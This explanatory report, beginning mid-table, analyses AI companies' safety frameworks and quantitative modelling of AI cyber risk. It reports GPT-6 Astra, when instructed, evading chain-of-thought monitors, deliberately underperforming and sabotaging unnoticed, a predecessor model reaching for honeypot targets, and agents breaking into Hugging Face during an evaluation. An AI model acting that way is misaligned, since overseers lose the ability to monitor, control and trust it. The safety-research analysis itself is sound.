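| Evidence that the pairs keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta and OpenAI 25%, six companies at 10% or below |
| Rule to halt development | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI 50%, the rest 25% or below |

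No company stated a tolerance with both a severity and a probability. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if economic losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said how likely such an event could be before it became unacceptable. Without a value for T, nobody can calculate the required c, even with a perfect risk model.

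Google DeepMind did best on the pairing itself because it linked its capability thresholds to RAND security levels and explained why. For example, it wanted strong security for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, since theft of such a model might have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But its explanation didn't estimate the risk that would remain with that security in place.

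The rules on halting are weaker than they first appear. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise wouldn't apply if a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe, even though Meta's model would give attackers a second source of help.

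Companies can also change thresholds after a model has reached them. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Google DeepMind also made its threshold for automated AI research vaguer, replacing a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or learned from experience unless it explains the change.

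The percentages deserve less weight than the gaps they describe. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from its framework, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's scheme. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers only documents, so a company with good practices and brief documents would score badly. But any reader of the frameworks can check that they don't state any probabilities.

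The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found no public safety framework for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI described their thresholds mostly in words, and neither clearly connected them to particular tests or scores. xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But it didn't connect these limits to threat scenarios or say which safeguards would follow if a model exceeded them.

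xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions shows how easily the two kinds of indicator can get mixed up. A model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses 19 of every 20 questions has the same answer rate as one that knows nothing and refuses just as often. The limit therefore works as a control indicator, although xAI used it as its risk threshold. It also comes close to the measurable safeguard threshold that Stelling and colleagues said no company had. The two assessments disagree about Meta as well. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for containment KCIs because it restricts access according to a model's risk level, while the Future of Life Institute found no KCIs corresponding to Meta's KRIs. Assessors need a stricter definition of a control indicator before anyone can rely on comparisons between companies.

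### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic has since moved further away from paired thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Stelling and colleagues scored, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

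The indicators in version 3.4 are still capabilities described in words. One threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The most measurable threshold concerns automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

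Anthropic describes the controls in more detail. For the weapons threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, restricted access for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. For automated research, it plans to improve its internal testers until they are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic could measure that, but the result would only show that the internal testers were better than the outsiders. Both groups might miss a jailbreak that an attacker later finds.

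There is no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Under the recommendations for the industry, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request outside reviews of these reports.

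Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to halt, but it doesn't justify leaving out the numbers. Anthropic could publish its estimate of the remaining risk, and the level it considers acceptable for the industry, without promising to stay below that level if other developers don't.

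### OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI can't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so.

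A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the benchmark's material, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

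This is strong evidence of capability, but no score marks when a model becomes Critical. The definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI's staff had to decide whether the results were enough. They apparently chose the more cautious reading, which brought stricter safeguards. A numerical KRI threshold would have left less room for a more lenient reading.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If these refusals reduced risk by 91.5%, the remaining risk would be within a 1% annual tolerance only if the risk without safeguards were below about 11.8% a year (1% ÷ 0.085). OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of that risk or a tolerance. The refusal rate is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success,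 an attacker would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The chance of real damage should be lower because OpenAI has further defences, including classifiers, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. But it hasn't published a figure for all the safeguards together, which the condition requires.

Stronger controls also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A required control level would give OpenAI some basis for deciding how much of this disruption is necessary.

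To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI used "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model with no failures in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. A model that misbehaved in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row.

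Chain-of-thought monitoring also became less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall, so these results don't show that it would do this unprompted. But they are evidence that c can fall as k rises, so a developer can't assume that safeguards that worked for one model will work as well for the next.

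OpenAI again stated its tolerance as a requirement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its published control figures mostly compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an improvement on the previous model doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI did slow down, however, pausing some training for two weeks and restarting its large reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) only on 28 August 2026, after it had set new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from the same month, attributes the stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The pause resembles the halt that Campos and colleagues call for, but OpenAI worked out important parts of the control requirement after it had built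 the model. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that OpenAI's framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. By mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

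## The scenario model between a score and a harm

Nobody can apply the rule R(k, c) ≤ T without a way to calculate R, the yearly risk from an AI model with score k under controls c. In their methodology paper of December 2025, Murray and colleagues propose a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose the risk scenarios, each a sequence of events from an actor's decision to the resulting harm.
2. Break each scenario into parameters that a specialist can estimate.
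3. Estimate the baseline risk.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, for the parameters.
5. Estimate how the parameters change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly harm.

So far they have tested the procedure in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also suit biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not claim it would suit diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption, which build up through many effects over time.

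### The formula

A risk model for misuse has four factors:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $0.5 million in damage. That makes 400 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million in yearly harm. If AI raises every factor by half, to 150 groups, six attempts each, a 7.5% success rate and $0.75 million per success, yearly harm rises about fivefold, to $50.6 million, because the four factors multiply and 1.5<sup>4</sup> is about 5.06.

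Actors and attempts are separate factors because AI can affect them in different ways. Easier or more profitable attacks may attract new criminals, while faster work lets existing ones attack more often.

The probability of success is usually the most complicated factor, so the method splits it into steps. The 5% might be the product of the probabilities of getting into a network (0.5), gaining administrator rights (0.5), spreading to other computers (0.4) and encrypting the files (0.5). If AI adds ten percentage points to each step, the chance of success becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 10.8%, more than double. The proportional gain is largest at the hardest step, where ten points raise the probability by a quarter, compared with a fifth at the other steps. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimate every step by ten points will more than double the estimated risk, even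 though none of their answers looks far wrong.

Smaller steps are easier to estimate, and they show where better defences would help most. But a detailed list of steps will leave out some routes that an expert would include in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so the combined figure may not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when data exist for its outcome but not for its parts.

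### Choosing the scenarios

Each cyber scenario combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues classify actors by RAND's five levels of hacking operation, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). Five levels, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They dropped scenarios that closely resembled others, those in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, and unrealistic combinations such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure. After regrouping the targets and redefining the attacks with cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios.

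| Actor | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using purchased passwords | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell access to other criminals | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Organisations with money or valuable data |
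| OC3 | Ransomware | Small companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Small infrastructure facilities |
| OC4 | Sabotage of industrial controls | Large infrastructure facilities |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that changes its form | Targets of interest to states |

The pairs of small and large targets test whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. All nine models measure harm in dollars, although an attack on a hospital or power station could also kill people.

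Because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, the average increase across the nine probably overstates AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. Their preference for historically common attacks tends to understate it, since it leaves out new kinds of actor and attack. They thought this omission acceptable for a twelve-month forecast because new kinds of attack would probably make up only a small part of the risk. None of the nine scenarios has an AI agent as the attacker, but seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

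The nine scenarios also don't add up to total cyber risk, so a developer can't compare their sum with a tolerance for all cyberattacks. The methodology paper suggests translating the overall limit into a limit for each scenario. For example, if a developer's limit for ransomware is $40 million a year and one scenario represents a quarter of ransomware losses, that scenario's limit would be $10 million. This works only while the share stays the same. If AI makes criminals switch from large companies to small ones, one scenario could exceed its limit even if total losses didn't rise.

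### The baseline and the indicators

Much of the baseline data is two or three years old, which suits an estimate of risk without AI, but the data has large gaps. Criminals publish little about failed attacks, and victims often keep quiet about successful ones or never notice them. In one ransomware model, several probabilities come with notes that the source material is weak.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false probabilities. They falsified three of the twelve in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the explanations to match, and told the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values. He questioned all three, which they take as a sign that the review process works. Some of his objections were mild, however. When they raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%, he called the figures "probably a little high"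 and suggested about 60%. The test also used only one expert, and a reviewer who had not been warned might miss more errors.

For indicators, the researchers looked for benchmarks that the best AI models had not yet mastered, that other researchers accepted, and whose tasks resembled steps in the scenarios. They also wanted scoring that didn't depend on another AI model, and tasks that they could rank by difficulty. They considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find flaws in software.

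Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or information. The phishing scenario therefore has to use a score on technical tasks as a proxy for the ability to write a convincing email, a gap that Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Specialists, or language models simulating them, then estimate most parameters at several levels of benchmark difficulty.

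### Combining the steps

The cyber report takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods with 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access and stealing data. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. When a tactic involves several techniques, the report uses one of three rules to combine their success rates, which might be 30% for getting into a network with a phishing email and 20% for getting in through a flaw in a web server.

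- Under AND, the attacker needs both techniques to work. The chance is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.
- Under OR, either technique is enough and the attacker can try both. The chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.
- Under CHOICE, either technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. If attackers pick each equally often, the chance is 25%.

CHOICE suits a thief who could smuggle data out over the network or through an insider with a USB stick, but who would risk exposure by trying both. The AND and OR calculations assume that the two techniques succeed or fail independently. If the same security team tends to catch both, the true probability under OR is below 44%.

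Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right overall probability only if each one is conditional on success in the steps before it. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. Across all groups, each step has a 50% success rate, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 41%, because most of the groups that reach the second step are skilled. The cyber report therefore has experts estimate the chance of each step given success in the previous one. In this example, that chance is 82% for the second step, but an expert who overlooked the condition would estimate 50%.

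The whole model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The root is the benchmark score, expressed as the hardest task the AI model can complete. Arrows lead from the root to the numbers of actors and attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success, and from these to yearly harm. An analyst can set the root to a given score, even one no AI model has yet reached, and get the corresponding estimate of harm. If the AI model's ability is uncertain, the analyst can instead enter a range of scores with a probability for each.

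A network can also include common causes, such as a node for the attacker's skill that affects several steps. Murray and colleagues left such nodes out of the cyber models for simplicity, relying instead on the benchmark score and the conditional questions to capture the links between steps.

### From best guesses to a distribution

For each parameter, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then fits a curve to these answers. For probabilities, the curve is a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For counts and dollar amounts, it is a PERT distribution, a related curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6.

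Suppose the curve for damage per success runs from $0.1 million to $1.7 million and peaks at $0.3 million. The mean is (0.1 + 1.2 + 1.7) / 6, or $0.5 million, as in the invented example. An analyst who multiplied best guesses would use $0.3 million and estimate yearly harm at $6 million instead of $10 million.

A Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws, combines the curves. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the yearly harm. After many rounds, the results form a distribution. Each round uses only one expert's curves because mixing experts can produce totals that none of them believes. Suppose one expert believes that 50 groups make eight attempts each a year, and another that 200 groups make two each. Both expect 400 attempts a year, but mixing their answers would give 100 attempts in some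 rounds and 1,600 in others.

The distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. That makes it hard to compare with a tolerance such as Campos and colleagues' 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, which limits rare large losses rather than the average. To compare them, a developer would have to state its tolerance as expected harm or also simulate individual attacks. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would separate the experts' uncertainty from the yearly variation, but they haven't used it.

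### How the assumptions bias the result

The models assume that every step is necessary and that each one either succeeds or fails completely. This probably makes the estimates too low, because real attackers can often manage with less. The reviewer in the falsification test said that getting about 60% of the data is often enough for extortion. In the invented example, if the attackers could skip the step that has a 40% chance of success, their overall chance of success would be 12.5% instead of 5%. The models also don't capture how partial success can work against attackers, for instance when a clumsy break-in leaves traces that defenders find later.

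Risk analysts often add a "leak" term for routes to success that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which also biases the result downwards. An extra, independent route with a 2% chance of working would raise the 5% chance of success to 6.9%. The leak term could affect uplift more than it affects the baseline, because a capable AI model may find routes that human attackers have never used.

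Another assumption is that the number of attackers doesn't depend on their chance of success. Suppose an expert thinks two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI helps little, and 100 groups succeed 5% of the time. In the second, it helps a lot, and 300 groups succeed 15% of the time. If each group makes four attempts a year and each success causes $0.5 million in harm, yearly harm is $10 million in the first future and $90 million in the second, for an average of $50 million. A simulation that draws the two factors separately averages 200 groups and a 10% success rate, which gives only $40 million. Such a simulation underestimates harm if a higher chance of success attracts more criminals. It could overestimate harm if most of the newcomers are less skilled and the experts forget that they lower the average success rate.

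Thin tails are probably a more serious problem. Beta and PERT curves have fixed upper limits, but cyberattacks are likely to include rare disasters that do far more damage than a typical attack. If one success in 1,000 cost $1 billion and the rest averaged $0.5 million, the mean would be about $1.5 million. Yearly harm in the invented example would then rise from $10 million to $30 million, although the disaster would happen only about once in 50 years. Murray and colleagues accept that their method is likely to underestimate such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

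Another assumption makes the estimates too high. The scenario models hold defences fixed while attackers improve, although defenders can use AI too. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or so, but it is less convincing for an AI model that doesn't exist yet, because defenders will have had more time to prepare.

The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI model, so they estimate R(k, 0), the risk without safeguards. This assumption is roughly right for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, but it overstates the risk from a well-protected service. Murray and colleagues say that adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access would correct this. The calculation could then also include the key control indicators.

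Some biases raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody knows their relative sizes, so a developer can't treat the estimate as a safe upper limit. Ratios are more reliable than totals, but a tolerance set in dollars requires totals. For example, if including rare disasters would triple the average damage both with and without AI, an estimate that omits them gives dollar figures that are too low by a factor of three, but the correct proportional increase.

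### Cost instead of probability

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure the cost of an attack instead of its chance of success. They argue that AI is dangerous in hacking mainly because it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven representative types of attack, from phishing to the use of unknown software flaws. Murray and colleagues used these seven as a starting point for their own scenarios.

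To find which stages of an attack are expensive, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. On average, "weaponization", which includes writing the malware, made up 36% of the cost and reconnaissance 19%. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, an average attack would become 18% cheaper. Making the installation stage free would save only about 3%.

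Some of the probability models give reconnaissance and weaponization (preparing the tools) a 100% chance of success, because an attack can't begin without them. These models can only represent AI's help at these stages as more attempts or better odds in later steps. Yet the two stages took more than half of the resources in the Google estimates, so an expert who considers only whether each step succeeds could easily miss much of what AI changes.

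A cost estimate doesn't show how much harm will follow. Attacks that are 18% cheaper might lead to many more attempts, or to hardly any if criminals lack suitable victims. The cost shares also come from famous attacks priced at Google salaries, so they may not apply to ordinary fraud. In the researchers' own test, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. That test mainly measured success rates, which the researchers then used as evidence of possible savings.

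Murray and colleagues prefer probability to cost because it suits more kinds of risk and doesn't require converting time, money and knowledge into a single unit. But they call the two approaches complementary and concede that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift. A sensible combination would use cost to estimate the number of attempts and probability to estimate whether each one succeeds.

### Broad bands instead of exact figures

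*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives up precision to cover more risks. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from a capability and backwards from a bad outcome. Besides misuse, this covers a system that competently does something harmful, one that fails at something useful, and combinations of the two. The risk models in the cyber report all start with a human attacker, so they would miss most of these cases.

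The assessors then place likelihood and severity in bands that each span roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues' summary defines likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm. With invented values of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.05, the likelihood is 0.0009, which falls in the band between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. An assessor who put the second probability at 0.05 would get 0.00225, which is one band higher.

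Bands express such rough estimates more honestly, but they can hide changes that matter. In the invented cyber example, harm rose from $10 million to about $50 million a year, and both figures would fall in a $10 million to $100 million band. From that band, an assessor could tell that harm was below a limit of $1 billion, but not whether it exceeded a limit of $40 million. Broad bands therefore seem most useful for a first look at many scenarios, with detailed models for those close to the limit. Murray and colleagues warn that the number of possible scenarios may be overwhelming, so even the first look could be a lot of work.

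### Lessons from other industries

In their review of five safety-critical industries, Touzet and colleagues propose that a risk model should closely link the causal path to harm with numerical estimates, and that those estimates should account for dependencies. SaferAI produced both this review and the cyber models, which meet the first requirement but only part of the second because they leave out the effect of success on the number of attackers.

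Touzet and colleagues also consider who should do the modelling. In one possible arrangement, national regulators would require companies to do it under international guidelines, and the results would show whether a new AI model stays within a preset tolerance before it is certified for release. The guidelines would need to cover the modelling assumptions as well as the general method. Otherwise, in the invented example, a company could report either $10 million or $30 million in yearly harm depending only on how it treated rare disasters.

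## Turning a benchmark score into a probability

A scenario model uses a benchmark score to adjust the attacker's chance of success at each step. Nobody has observed enough criminals attempting the same step with AI models of different ability to measure how large the adjustment should be. Murray and colleagues therefore ask specialists to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and to estimate how likely the attacker is to complete the step with that model's help. They repeat the question for harder tasks, and a curve through the answers gives a probability for the difficulty levels in between.

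### Cybench and first solve time

The tasks in their pilot study of March 2025 came from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking contests. Contestants look for a weakness in a program and exploit it to obtain a secret string, the "flag". In one task, a login page asks for a name, a password and a one-time code. The program's files contain the name and password, and a mistake in how the program checks the one-time code lets an attacker skip that step. An AI model works on the task by typing commands into a Linux computer and reading the output. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

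Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

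First solve time is more objective than the points that contest organisers assign in advance, but it is still rough. It depends on which teams entered, so times from different contests are hard to compare. Several specialists in the pilot also pointed out that a task can take a long time because it is tedious or requires obscure knowledge.

### The pilot study

In the scenario, a criminal group attacks an S&P 500 company. It sends carefully targeted phishing emails, gets into the company's systems and installs malware, then spreads through the network to steal data or money or demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues asked the specialists about only one step, developing and deploying the malware. The specialists had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the AI model. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated the baseline probability of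 success, without AI, at 25%.

The pilot used five Cybench tasks, all related to malware and more useful to an attacker than to a defender. It followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". IDEA is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. For each task, the procedure was:

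1. Each specialist read a description of the task and wrote down a probability and a short reason (7.5 minutes).
2. The specialists compared their answers in a moderated discussion (5 minutes).
3. Each specialist gave a revised probability (2.5 minutes).
4. After the workshop, the researchers averaged the revised probabilities.

In IDEA, participants use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they don't have to agree. One specialist in the pilot first answered 75% for the easiest task and changed it to 30% after the discussion.

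Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. That left five people's estimates for the three hardest tasks. The participants had worked in two separate groups, A and B, and the averages below come from their individual revised estimates.

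| Task | First solve time | What the task requires | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Finding text hidden in a malicious script | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Exploiting a memory flaw in a network program | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | Running code despite a filter on characters and words | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | Escaping from a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% |
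| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | Getting commands past a web firewall | 72% | 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Individual answers for the hardest task varied more widely than this second range, from 38% to 75%.

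The order of the tasks may also have affected the results. Everyone saw them from easiest to hardest, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Giving the tasks to different people in different orders would show how much this matters. Fifteen minutes is also very little time to judge a task that took the fastest human team hours.

### Why the two groups disagreed

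On the fourth task, the three members of group A gave 60%, 55% and 60%, while both remaining members of group B gave 33%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such a complex problem would help them a great deal. One member thought the task's many restrictions made it more realistic than the earlier ones. Group B argued that a contest task is a neat, isolated problem, whereas making malware that works inside a company means handling many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals know how to build good tools around a language model. One member of group B admitted that he or she couldn't have solved the task in four hours, but still answered only 35% before the discussion and 33% after it.

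Discussion widened the gap between the groups. Their averages for this task were about 52% and 34% before it and 58% and 33% afterwards, mostly because one member of group A had moved from 40% to 55%. Each group settled on its own line of reasoning and never had to answer the other's. With so few people, one persuasive speaker could have produced much of the gap. A further round in which the groups exchanged reasons would have been a useful check.

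The difference can change a release decision. Suppose expected damage without AI is $20 million a year, and AI affects only this step. Expected damage with AI would then be about $26 million a year under group B's estimate and about $47 million under group A's. If the limit were $40 million, the release would be acceptable only under group B's estimate.

Further tests wouldn't settle this, because the question already specified what the model could do. The groups disagreed about how much that ability would help a criminal. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap, meaning the distance between what an evaluation measures and what it implies for the real world. They suggest that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements are meaningful, rather than from having too few.

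### The objection that cyber evaluations miss real-world risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) objects to treating benchmark success as direct evidence of risk. (Both authors work at Cisco and took part in the pilot.) Attackers must adopt a capability before it can do harm, and they are more likely to adopt it if it saves money, lets them attack many more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

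Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models write fluent emails and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. An industry group saw a sudden drop in spring 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Writing the emails was probably not what held scammers back, although slow adoption could also explain the figures. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an AI model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

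Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own evaluation, with 100 everyday technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely refused, and answered correctly between 33% and 55% of the time. The researchers still judged the risk to be only moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had the skills. This is an informal judgement without probabilities, and it applies to the chatbots of 2024. The researchers expected that more automated tools could change it.

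The scenario models address part of the objection by estimating the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage separately. But the problem of measuring the wrong skill remains at every step. Murray and colleagues accept this, and doubt that building more hacking contests for AI models will help. They recommend using evaluations that more closely resemble the real step and combining methods that have different weaknesses. They also want researchers to study why specialists disagree about a test's validity.

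Uplift studies are their main example of a closer measure. For the malware step, researchers could give an AI model to some teams and not to others, then compare how often each group gets working malware past realistic defences. This would replace most of the guesswork about how much the model helps an attacker, though volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like criminals.

Specifying the scenarios better is an easier improvement. Participants in the pilot asked how strong the company's defences were, how well the criminals could use a language model and how much time they had. They also asked whether the model could solve the task reliably or had managed it only once. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues settle the last question by defining the "hardest task" as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, while also solving the easier ones and usually failing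 at harder ones. Specialists also get calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters challenge their reasons. A single scenario can take the specialists up to a month of part-time work. These changes should remove misunderstandings, but groups A and B disagreed even though they understood the question.

### Choosing a benchmark

Murray and colleagues want a benchmark to be relevant to the scenario, which specialists have to confirm. They also want it to have a fairly small number of realistic, self-contained tasks that can be ordered by difficulty, rather than thousands of multiple-choice questions. They avoid scoring by another AI model, because a change in that model would make old and new scores incomparable. Apart from relevance, they adopted these criteria to keep the work simple, and they say that later studies could relax them.

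Two of their other criteria are hard to meet together. Other researchers must accept the benchmark, as shown by citations and its use on prominent leaderboards, while the best AI models must still score well below the maximum. A benchmark needs time to collect citations, and in that time AI models improve and its solutions may end up in their training data. Citations also show only that a test is popular, and a popular test may not measure what it is supposed to.

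Few benchmarks include a measure of difficulty like first solve time. For the rest, a language model ranks the tasks three times, first by scoring each task's difficulty, then by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and finally by repeatedly picking the hardest. The researchers combine the three rankings and report high agreement between the result and a ranking made by human specialists.

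### Does solving a hard task imply solving the easier ones?

The question for the experts only makes sense if AI models solve tasks roughly in order of difficulty. In the opening example, a model solved 24 of Cybench's 40 tasks. If those are the 24 easiest, the hardest of them marks the model's level, and an analyst can read the probability off the curve. If the model instead solved some very hard tasks and missed some easy ones, it doesn't match any level that the experts considered.

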